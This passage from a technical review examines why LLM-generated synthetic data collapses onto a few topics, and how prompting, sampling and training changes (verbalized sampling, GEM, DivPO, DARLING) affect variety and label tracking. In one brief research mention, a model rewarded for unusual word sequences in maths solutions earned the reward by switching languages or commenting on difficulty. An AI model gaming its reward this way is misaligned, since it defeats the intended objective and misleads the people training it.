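Adding unrelated, randomly shuffled text to the prompt increased the variety of the models' answers more than giving them personas did. A persona should give a model more reason to choose a different colour than irrelevant words do, so the personas seem to have had little influence. However, Murthy and colleagues compared released models that may differ in several ways, so their results can't isolate preference training as the cause.

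A direct test would generate several items per label from each public version of Olmo 3, using one template and a long list of labels. If post-training causes collapse across labels, the same few topics should make up a growing share of the items under most labels, and the mutual information between label and topic should fall. If post-training only narrows each label to its own most common topic, the items within each label should become less varied while the mutual information holds steady or rises.

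## Changing the prompt and the generation procedure

People who use a finished model can't change its training, but they control what each prompt contains, whether one call has access to the results of another, and which items they keep. Changing these could widen the variety of topics, tie items more closely to their labels, or both, but most studies test only whether the variety widens.

### Separate calls and a shared memory

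*Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (April 2026) measured near-duplication when a script repeats one request without any labels. The researchers had gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, write five exam questions for introductory biology and computer science in each of 200 separate calls. Of the questions from the last 50 calls, 34% were near-duplicates of questions from the first 50, meaning their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.85. The figure was 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging. Each figure comes from a single run.

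New questions become rarer only because there are more old ones to repeat. The paper calls this a progressive loss of diversity, but the model doesn't change between calls. Every call draws from the same probabilities, so any two groups of 50 batches should overlap by about the same amount. Picking at random from about 600 equally likely questions would produce the same 34%.

The remedy, Dynamic Context Evolution, gives each call some information about the earlier ones. For every batch, the script goes through these steps:

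1. It lists in the prompt the ten most recently accepted ideas, five ideas from the most crowded regions of the embedding space, and the number of ideas in each category so far.
2. It adds one of four strategies in rotation. The model has to fill the emptiest categories, reverse an assumption behind recent ideas, borrow from another industry, or obey an extreme constraint, such as packaging that costs nothing to make.
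3. The model writes five ideas and estimates how likely another model would be to produce each one. The script discards any idea with an estimate of 0.10 or more.
4. The script discards any remaining idea whose similarity to a stored idea is above 0.85, and stores the rest.

The prompts ask for broad exploration in the first 40% of batches and for gap-filling after that.

With this procedure, the share of near-duplicates fell to zero for all three subjects. That was almost guaranteed, because the filter and the measurement used the same embeddings and threshold. When the researchers measured the packaging ideas with a different embedding model, the share was still zero, but with that model the share for plain prompting was only 0.8%.

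The number of clusters is more informative. In three packaging runs, the full method ended with 17 or 18 clusters of ideas, while plain prompting ended with 2, 14 and 17. In single runs, deleting duplicates alone gave 9 clusters and changing the prompt alone gave 17, so changing the prompt probably accounts for most of the added breadth. However, these counts depend on the clustering program's settings. With the minimum cluster size set to three ideas, plain prompting averaged more clusters (32.7) than the full method (19.7).

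Filtering by the model's probability estimates seems to have done little. When the prompt didn't ask for unusual ideas, the model gave 85% of its packaging ideas an estimate of 0.10 or more. When the prompt asked for estimates below 0.10, the duplicate filter removed 50 of the 1,000 ideas and the threshold removed none. The model may have written more unusual ideas or just lowered its estimates.

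The whole procedure costs $0.50 to $0.60 per 1,000 candidates, nearly all of it for generation. Most projects can afford that, but the study doesn't show whether the procedure would help items match a list of labels.

A shared memory could even work against the labels. If four labels share a memory that forbids any topic already used, the four items will be about four different topics. But if the model ignores the labels, each label will get one of those topics at random, and a recovery test will identify the right label only 25% of the time. The memory can also block a topic that a later label needs. If the item for "generosity" has already used a household budget, the item for "thrift" can't use one. With a list of labels, it is safer to forbid known default topics, such as faulty reports, than to forbid every topic already used.

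### Richer labels and source passages

The odds illustration for the causes of default topics also suggests why a fuller label should help. A single word may be weak evidence for any one topic, and extra detail strengthens it. Suppose the word "patience" favours a suitable topic by 3 to 1, and a definition adds a factor of 10, making it 30 to 1. If the template alone puts the odds of a suitable topic at 1 to 20, adding the definition raises the share of items on a suitable topic from 13% to 60%.

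A prompt can define the target label and distinguish it from similar ones, for instance by stating that patience is about waiting and perseverance is about effort. It can also specify other attributes, such as the setting or the people involved. Yu, Zhuang and colleagues described language models as "attributed" generators of training data in 2023.

How the script chooses an attribute determines whether it improves target tracking. If the script draws a setting at random for every item, the items will vary more, but the setting, rather than the label, may determine the topic. If someone writes separate settings for each label, such as waiting rooms and slow repairs for patience, the added variety also separates the labels. Some attributes have little influence. In experiments by Murthy and colleagues, personas added less variety than irrelevant text.

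*Generating Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation in Enterprise Settings* (Filice, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) tested defined attributes together with source passages. Its tool, DataMorgana, writes questions for testing systems that answer from a collection of documents. For each question, it picks a document at random, picks one category from each of several lists, and puts the categories' descriptions in the prompt. The default lists allow 64 combinations and include how the user phrases the question and how much they know. In the comparison prompt, only the document changed. Both methods used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

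| Documents | Similarity between questions, plain prompt | Similarity, with categories | Answerable from the document, plain prompt | Answerable, with categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government information for citizens | 0.260 | 0.178 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Internal government reports | 0.396 | 0.213 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Coronavirus research | 0.301 | 0.249 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia | 0.068 | 0.052 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

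A model judge scored answerability from 0 to 1. In all four collections, the categories made the questions more varied but less likely to be answerable from their documents. Filice and colleagues suggest that the plain prompt produced more answerable questions because the model could choose a type of question that suited the document. If we treat each document as the target, the categories made the questions match their targets slightly less closely.

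The plain prompt's result on Wikipedia may be the most useful one for someone with a list of labels. The average similarity between questions was only 0.068, even though the instructions never changed, because the articles were about very different things. Source passages can therefore prevent repetition even with a fixed template, provided that the passages differ. Each passage also has to suit its label. A diary entry about a long wait would help an item about patience, but a random passage would produce an item about whatever the passage describes.

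A model can also interpret a label too literally. In *GenQA*, Chen, Qadri and colleagues (2024) generated millions of questions with Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model. Requests for a question about cultural anthropology tended to produce questions about the discipline itself, such as who its father was. The researchers therefore asked for a question that only an expert in the subject could answer but that was not about the subject, and banned the subject's name from the question. The same approach suits personality traits, since a scenario can call for patience without discussing it.

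### One label, two prompts

Here is an invented example, using the template from the earlier set of ten traits. The bare prompt is "Write a short scenario that tests whether a person shows patience." The model returns an item on its default topic:

> Tom explains the same mistake in a report to a new colleague for the fourth time.

The richer prompt adds a definition, a contrast, a setting and two exclusions:

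> Patience means accepting a slow process when hurrying would be easier. It differs from perseverance, which means continuing when something is difficult. Write a short scenario set in a home workshop in which a person can either wait or hurry. Don't use the word "patience" or mention reports.

The model now writes:

> Rosa is varnishing a chair. The tin says to leave a day between coats, but after two hours the first coat feels dry.

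For the recovery check, suppose a judge labels each item ten times, choosing from the ten traits each time. The judge picks patience five times for Tom's item and tact or humility the other five, but picks patience nine times for Rosa's item. Rosa's item, which came from the richer prompt, is both off the default topic and easier to match to its label.

The workshop might have determined the topic, so one more check is necessary. The script sends the richer prompt again with the same workshop, but replaces "patience" with "thrift" and its definition. If the model writes about drying varnish again, the setting is determining the topic. If it writes about whether to mend an old chair or buy a new one, the label has changed the problem within the same setting, as target tracking requires. One good item could be luck, so anyone trying this should repeat both checks with several items for a sample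 of labels.

### Asking for several items at once

A model that writes a list in one call can avoid repeating earlier entries because they are in its context. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with colours. When they asked Gemini for a random colour 1,000 times, they got 33 different answers. When they instead asked for a numbered list of 100 colours, followed by the colour at a position the script chose at random, they got 383. When they also asked for 100 variants of that colour and picked one the same way, they got 782.

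The method works partly because a common colour takes up only one place on the list, so it is no more likely to be chosen than a rare one. Two prompts for writing exam questions used the same idea. One supplied a topic and asked for 40 subtopics, while the other let the model list its own topics first. They gave the most varied questions of the prompts compared, but only the first would suit a list of labels, because the second lets the model decide what to write about.

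More recent models still have trouble making random choices one call at a time. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 separate requests for a travel destination produced only two different places, while one request for a set of destinations with probabilities produced about 35. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds the same mismatch and traces it to post-training. It is therefore better for the script to make the random choice. For "patience", the script could request 40 situations that require patience, pick one with a random number generator, and request an item about it in a second call.

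Lists can also help when each call already has a different input. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of AI systems that handle email, used a model to rewrite many different messages in particular styles. With one rewrite per call, the model reused a stock opening across messages. The researchers switched to six candidates per call, each assigned a different framing, and kept the acceptable one whose opening words had appeared least often so far. This rule varies the openings, but anyone who wants items to follow their labels would also need a recovery check.

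### Verbalized sampling

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds to a request for a list by also asking the model to give a probability for each entry. Instead of "Tell me a joke about coffee", the prompt might be "Generate five jokes about coffee with their probabilities."

The method is based on one explanation of mode collapse. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If the people who rate answers for preference training have this *typicality bias*, they will reward conventional answers even when others are equally good.

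To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public set of rated answers. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. The researchers used the probability that a base model gave to each answer as a measure of how typical it was, and modelled the rating for helpfulness as

reward = true usefulness + α × log(probability under the base model)

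A positive α means that answers get higher ratings for being typical. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07, so the link is statistically very clear.

It is less clear that the link is a bias. One of two equally correct answers can be better organised or easier to follow, and a base model may assign that answer a higher probability. Raters who prefer it would then be rewarding a real advantage. The raters were also judging helpfulness, and their ratings may not be a good guide to how people judge stories or test scenarios.

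If the bias is real, its effect on training follows from the formula for the optimum. Adding the typicality term to the reward gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp[true usefulness / β], with γ = 1 + α/β

Because γ is greater than 1, training shifts probability further toward answers that were already likely under the base model. Among equally useful answers, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature.

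Typicality bias could help or hurt with a list of labels. Suppose α equals β, so that γ is 2 and training squares the odds between two equally useful topics. If "courage" makes a rescue 1.5 times as likely as a faulty report, squaring raises the rescue's share from 60% to 69%. If a vaguer label gives its own topic odds of only 0.15:1, squaring cuts that topic's share from 13% to 2%. So typicality bias would narrow every label to its most likely topic, and would cause collapse across labels only where that topic is the default. This calculation assumes that raters like what is typical *for the prompt*. If they like text that is typical in general, default topics would gain under every label.

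Zhang and colleagues argue that a collapsed model's typical answer depends on the kind of prompt. When asked for one joke, the model typically gives the most common one, but a request for jokes with probabilities typically produces a varied set that resembles what the base model learned. The table compares the two kinds of list with separate requests. Figures are averages across models unless noted.

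| | One answer per request | List | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding diversity of poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Embedding diversity of stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Embedding diversity of jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| Human rating of poem diversity, 1 to 4 (one model) | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Human rating of story diversity (one model) | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Human rating of joke diversity (one model) | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
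| Share of possible correct answers found | 10% | 64% | 67% |

The last row comes from questions with at least 20 correct answers, such as "Name a US state". When Claude 4 Sonnet answered that question 100 times separately, it chose California 95 times and named only one other state. With verbalized sampling, it chose California 5 times and named 20 states.

Asking for a list accounted for 59% to 89% of the improvement over separate requests on the embedding measure. People saw a larger benefit from the probabilities for poems and stories, but they rated only about 30 pairs per method for each kind of writing. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no reliable advantage for verbalized sampling over a good list prompt. With GPT-4o and 100 answers per question, a plain request for all the answers reached 92.8% coverage, compared with 77.6% for the original verbalized sampling prompt.

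Quality fell slightly on average. A model judge's scores fell from 61.9 to 61.0 for poems, from 59.3 to 56.5 for stories and from 84.0 to 82.8 for jokes. Some models lost more, such as GPT-4.1, whose poem score fell from 68.6 to 63.7. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. Asking the model to think step by step before listing its answers raised poem diversity to 25.8% and quality to 64.7. Users can also ask for answers with probabilities below some threshold, and lower thresholds produced more variety in tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

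The added variety was useful for training. *Verbalized Sampling* had GPT-4.1 write three sets of 1,000 competition maths questions and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each. The model's average accuracy was 27.2% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on questions written without lists lowered it to 26.1%, while using questions written in lists raised it to 30.5%, and using questions written in lists with probabilities raised it to 32.7%.

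Most of these tests measured variety among answers to the same prompt, so they don't show whether the method helps items follow different labels. One experiment suggests that it might. Researchers asked GPT-4.1 for plausible but *wrong* solutions to 50 school maths problems, which conflicts with the model's tendency to solve problems correctly. It complied 34% of the time when asked for one solution, 65% when asked for a list and 74% when asked for a list with probabilities. Asking for several answers apparently helped the model follow an instruction that conflicted with its default. A label that conflicts with a default topic poses a similar problem, but the result may not carry over to a long list of traits.

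More variety isn't always an improvement. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' outputs are already more varied than the data they are supposed to match, so it is worth measuring how varied the items from a bare prompt are before trying to increase their variety.

### Several models with assigned aspects

Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, tried to reproduce the variety of people's comments on about 7,500 YouTube videos. They used 35 models from nine providers and compared four set-ups: one model or several, with or without assigned aspects. An aspect is a way of responding to a video, such as comparing a phone's specifications or making a joke. In the set-up with several models and assigned aspects, about 15 models commented on each video, each using a single aspect.

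Combining several models with assigned aspects brought the comments closer to the human range, although people's comments remained more varied. Tripto and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a mixture of models is more diverse than its members on average. The mixture may still be less diverse than its most diverse member, so adding repetitive models to one that already produces varied comments could reduce diversity.

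The aspects in the main experiment came from clusters of real comments on the same video, so the prompts contained information about the human answers the models were supposed to match. Most people who generate items don't have such information for their labels. The researchers also tried aspects that a model wrote for newer videos, which is closer to ordinary use.

The design assigns each model its own aspect. If it were copied with labels, one model would write all the items for patience and another all the items for courage, and a classifier could pass the recovery test by recognising each model's style. Every model should therefore write items for every label in the test.

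### Higher temperature

A higher temperature makes unlikely words more common, including words that have nothing to do with the label. If temperature acted on whole topics, to simplify, a temperature of 2 would reduce each set of odds to its square root. The template's odds of 20 to 1 against a rescue would fall to about 4.5 to 1, but the evidence from the label "courage" would also fall, from 30 to 1 to about 5.5 to 1. Raising the temperature weakens both the default and the label, until neither has any influence at very high temperatures.

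For example, suppose there are four labels, and an item written for any one of them is about the default topic 70% of the time, that label's own topic 27% of the time, and each of the other three labels' topics 1% of the time.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Default topic | 70% | 51% |
| Label's own topic | 27% | 31% |
| Other labels' topics | 3% | 18% |
| Total variety | 1.48 bits | 1.99 bits |
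| Mutual information | 0.41 bits | 0.23 bits |

Total variety rises by a third while the mutual information between label and topic falls by more than 40%. The default topic becomes less common, but most of its share goes to topics that belong to other labels.

Temperature acts on individual tokens, so raising it usually changes the topics only a little. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, separate requests for a destination produced extremely repetitive answers at temperatures of both 0.2 and 1. Temperature works better when combined with another method. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that changing the temperature further improved the balance of diversity and quality when the prompt already asked for a list of responses with probabilities.

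### Rewarding items that depend on their label

Someone with access to a model's probabilities can favour items that depend on their label by adapting the score that Li and colleagues used for chatbot replies:

log p(item | label) − λ log p(item)

Here λ sets how much credit an item loses for being likely whatever the label.

Suppose that for "patience" the model writes about a slow queue 13% of the time and a faulty report 87% of the time. Across all labels, it writes about the queue 3% of the time and the report 80% of the time. The report scores higher when λ is 0. The queue overtakes it once λ is above about 0.58, because the report is likely whatever the label.

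The same score can also favour nonsense. A garbled item might have a probability of 1 in 1,000 for "patience" and 1 in 100,000 overall. The label makes it 100 times more likely, so it outscores the queue item once λ is above about 0.61. With these figures, the sensible item wins only in a narrow range of λ.

In Li and colleagues' chatbot experiments, four stock replies made up 32% of the ordinary model's output on film subtitles. Subtracting each reply's general probability penalised fluent replies as well as dull ones, so some of the new replies were ungrammatical. The researchers tried two remedies.

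The first was to apply the penalty only to the opening words. Those words largely determine what the rest of the reply is about, and the grammatical errors tended to come later.

The second was to generate a long list of candidates in the ordinary way and then rank them with an equivalent formula. By Bayes' rule, log p(item) equals log p(item | label) + log p(label) − log p(label | item). Substituting this into the score, and dropping log p(label) because it is the same for every candidate, gives

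(1 − λ) log p(item | label) + λ log p(label | item)

The last term measures how easy it is to guess the label from the item, so this formula combines plausibility with a recovery test. For chatbots, the message replaces the label.

On Twitter conversations, ranking candidates this way raised the ratio of distinct two-word sequences to total words from 10.7% to 27.0%. Overlap with real replies also rose, from 4.31 to 5.22 on a standard measure, and human judges preferred the new replies by a modest margin. The method helped less with film subtitles, because nearly all the candidates it ranked were dull. The main experiments also kept 200 partial replies at each step, which *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018) describes as much more time-consuming than ordinary generation.

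Wang, Gui and colleagues monitored agents with cross-scoring, which relies on almost the same quantity. Someone with an open model could rank candidate items the same way, estimating p(item) by averaging over the labels on the list.

Most commercial services don't allow this, because they return probabilities for only the few most likely next tokens. A practical substitute is to request five candidates for a label, hide the label word and its obvious cues from a judge, and keep the fluent candidate whose label the judge guesses most reliably. If 70% of a model's items are on the default topic and the five candidates are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one is about something else.

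### Deleting duplicates and asking again

Deleting near-duplicates makes a set less repetitive but leaves some labels without an item. In the earlier set of 100 labels, 40 items share one topic, 20 share another, and the remaining 40 each have their own. Keeping one item per topic leaves 42 items, so 58 labels have none.

The number of items a filter removes depends on its similarity threshold. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, a threshold of 0.80 kept 869 of 1,000 packaging ideas, 0.85 kept 950 and 0.95 kept 999. At 0.85, the filter removed a larger share of exam questions, 15.5%, when a fixed prompt asked for unusual questions. In a list of 1,000 labels with one item each, that would leave 155 labels without an item. When the prompt changed from batch to batch, the filter removed 8.1%. Telling the model what to avoid therefore reduces the number of labels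 that need another attempt.

The script should request new items for the labels that lost their items. If each attempt had a 40% chance of producing an unused topic, replacing the 58 missing items would take about 145 more calls. The real number would probably be higher, since these labels are often the ones that influence the model least. If a label gets its own topic only 2% of the time, an unchanged prompt would need 50 attempts on average, so it makes more sense to add a definition, a contrast or a source passage before trying again.

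A simple duplicate filter keeps the first item it finds, so in an alphabetical list "courage" would keep its item and "thrift" would lose its own, even if both were about a household budget, which suits thrift better. It is better to keep the item that a recovery judge matches to its label most reliably. The judge should also check new items, because an item about something irrelevant can pass the duplicate filter.

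Retries also need a limit. When no candidate passed its checks, *Lost in the Request* allowed two repeat calls for most styles and three for the hardest one. If a label still has no acceptable item after a few attempts with a fuller prompt, a person should look at it. The label may mean nearly the same thing as another on the list, in which case the two could share a topic or one could come off the list.

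## Changing the training

Better prompts recover only some of the variety that post-training removes. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared stories that all began "Once upon a time". Instruction-tuned models wrote much less varied stories than their base models, even when the tuned models brainstormed ideas first or wrote several stories in one context. People who train their own models can also change the examples, the loss (the quantity that training minimises), the pairs of answers for preference training, or the reward. Researchers have mostly tested these changes by comparing repeated answers to the same prompt, so the results are mainly about variety within a label.

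### Fine-tuning on more human answers

The simplest change is to fine-tune on more answers from the people the model is supposed to resemble. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (September 2026), by Skobelev, Fithian and Han, tests whether ordinary supervised fine-tuning brings a model's variety to the human level. It measures variety by the *collision probability*, C, the chance that two independent answers to one prompt match. The collision ratio, R, is the model's C divided by the human C. If R is 2, the model has half as many effective answers as people do. If R is below 1, its answers are too varied.

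Skobelev and colleagues show that fine-tuning on limited data can cause either error. Averaged over many training runs,

R = 1 + (variance + squared bias + 2 Σ p(a) b(a)) / C(p)

where p(a) is the human share of answer a and b(a) is the average error in the model's probability for it. Variance measures how much the model's probabilities differ between runs. The first two terms in the brackets can only increase R, but the third can be negative if the model underestimates common answers.

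For example, suppose 80% of people answer yes and 20% no, so the human collision probability is 0.68. If one training run produces a model that says yes 100% of the time and another produces one that says yes 60% of the time, they average 80%, the same as people. But their collision probabilities are 1 and 0.52, which average 0.76, so R is 0.76/0.68, or 1.12. A model that has learned nothing and gives each answer half the time has an R of 0.74.

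The paper also proves that the collision probabilities of the model's answers and people's answers differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence between the two. A model that fits the human answers closely enough must therefore have about the right amount of variety. With a divergence of 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1. The bound is weak for long texts because the divergence adds up over tokens. If each of 100 tokens contributes 0.01, the bound is 1, which is already the largest possible difference between two probabilities.

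There were three experiments:

- *Artificial languages.* The researchers trained 10,000 small models on each of two languages with known probabilities. Some models were too repetitive and others too varied, depending on the starting model and the amount of data.
- *Surveys.* They fine-tuned four models with up to 4 billion parameters on answers to two American surveys and one international survey. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a multiple-choice question. Three models started with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth started near 1, but a little fine-tuning raised its ratio as high as 2.22. Beyond about 3,000 examples, every model's median was within 10% of 1 on every survey.
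- *Programming.* The same models each wrote 32 programs per problem, and the researchers compared the programs' structure. Median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 before fine-tuning and from 0.92 to 1.00 afterwards, on the same problems. Two models became less reliable, with the share of valid Python programs falling from 94.8% to 91.3% in one and from 99.0% to 91.5% in the other.

The prompts in the survey experiment varied the label by describing different groups, but R compares answers within one group. If 80% of a group say yes and the model says no 80% of the time, the collision probabilities are equal, so R is 1 even though the model is wrong about the group.

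An appendix comes closer to measuring target tracking by comparing the model's answer shares with each group's, using a distance that runs from 0 (identical shares) to 1 (no overlap). The median distance was between 0.32 and 0.76 before fine-tuning and between 0.06 and 0.11 afterwards. For people whose answers were not used in training or validation, it fell to between 0.19 and 0.28, though these samples were small and therefore noisy.

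A good fit doesn't show that the model changes its answers to match the group. If 70% of one group and 60% of another say yes, a model that says yes 65% of the time for both is only 5 percentage points off for each. The missing comparison is with a model that gives every group the overall average.

This remedy also requires thousands of human answers, which someone with a list of traits seldom has. The source of the examples also matters. Olmo's Think line lost most of its variety after training on examples from two other models, and role-play training narrowed simulated populations.

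*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) changes the form of the examples instead. The model learns to insert passages into its answers in which it writes more like a base model. Annotators rated its stories as more creative than the ordinary post-trained model's in 70.3% of cases, and the paper reports no loss of quality. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* continues a base model's pre-training on varied creative writing before applying reinforcement learning.

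### A loss that spares the alternatives

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning minimises *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the next token in the example. Suppose four possible tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the example contains the third. The update raises the third token's score by 0.8 and lowers the others by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, all multiplied by the learning rate. Repeated updates on this example alone move all the probability to the third token.

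Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, object that this suppresses reasonable alternatives. An example that says "I like coffee" makes "tea" less likely, even though nothing is wrong with tea. Their method, GEM, works as follows in its simplest form:

1. Find the token that the model considers most likely.
2. If it is the token in the example, stop.
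3. Otherwise, lower its score, raise the score of the example's token by the same amount, and repeat.

In the example with four tokens, only the first would lose anything to begin with.

The general version lowers scores according to a second set of probabilities, q, which are proportional to f^(1/β), where f is the model's own probability and β is a setting unrelated to the KL penalty. Setting β to 1 gives cross-entropy, and setting it to 0 gives the simple version. For a single choice, the average update is p − q, where p is the examples' frequencies. Training therefore settles where q equals p, so f is proportional to p^β.

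So with β between 0 and 1, the model learns a more even mix of continuations than its examples contain. If 80% of the examples continue with "report" and 20% with "rescue", a β of 0.5 would teach the model to write "report" 67% of the time and "rescue" 33%. A model that had learned the original 80/20 split would produce the same result when sampled at a temperature of 2. Like a higher temperature, GEM could therefore make rare alternatives more likely whether or not they suit the label.

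Li, Chen and colleagues tested models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and found that GEM performed about as well as cross-entropy on ordinary tasks. With repeated sampling, it improved an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 5 points on chat and 8 points on programming. It also reduced the loss of earlier abilities by 83%. These benefits come from making several different attempts at one prompt, so they don't show whether different labels produce different items.

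*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes another replacement for cross-entropy. It adapts *focal loss*, which gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts well.

### Preferring rare good answers

Preference training often contrasts the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, change how the pairs are chosen:

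1. Generate many answers to a prompt and score each for quality.
2. Put those near the top of the range of scores in one group and those near the bottom in another. A setting called ρ controls how near. At 10%, the top group contains every answer within a tenth of the range from the best.
3. Take the most unusual answer in the top group as the preferred one, and the most typical answer in the bottom group as the rejected one.
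4. Train on these pairs with DPO.

An answer can count as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, its words are rare in the group, or a model judge picks it.

The first experiment used a single prompt for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. The original Llama model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Across 10,000 answers, the number of different values averaged 24% of the number of valid answers for the original model. The best version of the new method, DivPO, raised this to 54%, while DPO run in the same way lowered it to 9%. Quality scores hardly changed.

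In the second experiment, the researchers trained the model on 5,000 story titles to list five keywords for each, then tested it on 1,000 new titles. Compared with DPO, DivPO with ρ at 30% made the keywords 74.6% more diverse and reduced quality by 6.4%. The original model then wrote one-paragraph stories from the keywords.

| Source of the keywords | Different words in the stories for a title | Quality score |
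|---|---|---|
| Original model | 766 | 0.161 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.164 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.163 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.160 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.153 |

These measurements compare stories with the same title, so they don't show whether the title still influences the story. One of the paper's examples suggests it may have less influence with DivPO. For "The Eyes of the World", the DPO model's most common keywords included "witness", "global", "gaze" and "vision", and a reader might guess the title from them. The DivPO model used nearly twice as many different words. Some, such as "omniscient" and "panoramic", fit the title well, but "maelstrom", "amulet" and "ennui" would suit many other titles. A recovery test on the 1,000 titles would show whether this is common.

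In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) keep the ordinary preference pairs but multiply each pair's loss by a weight. The weight increases with the average embedding distance between the preferred story and the other stories for the same prompt, so the model learns most from good stories that differ from the rest. Weights average 1 and can fall to 0. They trained on stories from r/WritingPrompts and used readers' upvotes to measure quality.

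The researchers generated four stories for each of 1,000 unseen prompts. Their best model, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, was nearly as varied in meaning as the human stories, and its quality score was only slightly below that of GPT-4o. Human judges then compared sets of summaries:

| New model compared with | Has the best story | More varied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68% to 24% | 100% to 0% |
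| Ordinary DPO | 50% to 34% (not significant) | 62% to 26% |

The judges were five of the paper's authors, but they didn't know which model had written which set. Quality fell when the training data had at most four stories per prompt, probably because many pairs then had a weight of 0. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored the quality but reduced the variety somewhat.

Some of the new model's variety may come from ignoring the prompt. For the prompt "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now," all four of GPT-4o's stories were about a new ruler or manager who doubts himself. The new model wrote about a president with a moral conflict, a bear prince who becomes king, a couple sheltering from a storm, and a child whose family hunts marine spirits. Judging by their one-sentence summaries, the last two have no king, even a metaphorical one. That may be fine on a forum where prompts are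 only inspiration, but not when the model is asked for a test of something specific, such as patience.

### Rewarding quality and difference together

DARLING, a reinforcement learning method, rewards each answer for its quality and for being different from other answers to the same prompt. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained a classifier to decide whether two answers are equivalent in meaning. An answer's difference score is the share of the other answers that are not equivalent to it, and the reward is

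reward = quality × difference

If two of four jokes about programming use the same pun on "bug", those two each have a difference score of 2/3, and the other two each have a score of 1. The reward multiplies the difference score by a quality score, so it is low for an unusual answer that is bad and for a good answer that most of the others repeat.

The main experiment used 10,000 real chat prompts with eight answers each. These results are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The win rates come from model judges, and the last column counts distinct answers to repeated prompts.

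| Training | General requests | Creative writing | Hard prompts | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 31.9% | 7.1% | 6.4% | 5.28 |
| Quality only | 48.7% | 61.1% | 33.9% | 2.08 |
| Quality only, without rescaling | 52.6% | 68.1% | – | 2.28 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 31.1% | 5.49 |

The paper's main comparison is between DARLING and ordinary quality-only training, but DARLING also omits a step that divides rewards by their standard deviation for each prompt. This rescaling magnifies noise when rewards are nearly equal, a problem that the filtering in *RAGEN-2* also addresses. Without rescaling, quality-only training did almost as well as DARLING on creative writing, so the reward for difference probably explains little of the gain in quality there. It explains most of the gain in variety. The slightly lower win rate on hard prompts could be due to chance.

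An example from a larger Llama model suggests a drawback of DARLING. A user asked for one shop to try for a leather wallet and said no explanation was needed. Before the training, the model answered "Amazon" all four times. Afterwards it named Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, but it explained each choice at length.

The results also depend on how difference is measured. When Li, Zhang and colleagues rewarded unusual four-word sequences in maths solutions instead, the model often earned the reward by switching languages or commenting on the problem's difficulty. Its accuracy on a single attempt was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for quality-only training and 26.9% for DARLING.

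*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses a determinant to measure how much the answers to a prompt differ. For two answers with similarity s, a standard determinant is 1 − s², which is 0.19 when s is 0.9 and 0.96 when s is 0.2. If any two answers in a larger group have identical embeddings, the determinant is 0.

Models can improve on these measures and still repeat themselves in deeper ways. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a workshop paper, found that models trained to preserve diversity still converged on the same emotional arcs and types of opening in creative writing. Its preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the data.

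### The same varied set for every label

A reward for difference within one prompt can reach its maximum even when the label has no effect. In the earlier example with four labels (thrift, courage, patience and honesty), suppose the model writes four items for each label, all of them fluent and all mentioning their label. A careless grader gives every item a quality score of 1, while a careful grader gives only 0.6 to items whose topic doesn't suit the label. The table shows the average reward under DARLING's formula.

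| What each label gets | Careless grader | Careful grader | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own topic four times | 0 | 0 | 2 bits |
| The same four topics as every other label | 1 | 0.70 | 0 bits |
| Four suitable topics that no other label gets | 1 | 1 | 2 bits |

The careless grader gives the same reward whether the model uses separate topics for each label or the same four topics for all of them. The model would probably settle on the same four if those are the topics it already writes about most easily. A model that follows every label perfectly but always uses the same topic for a given label also gets no reward.

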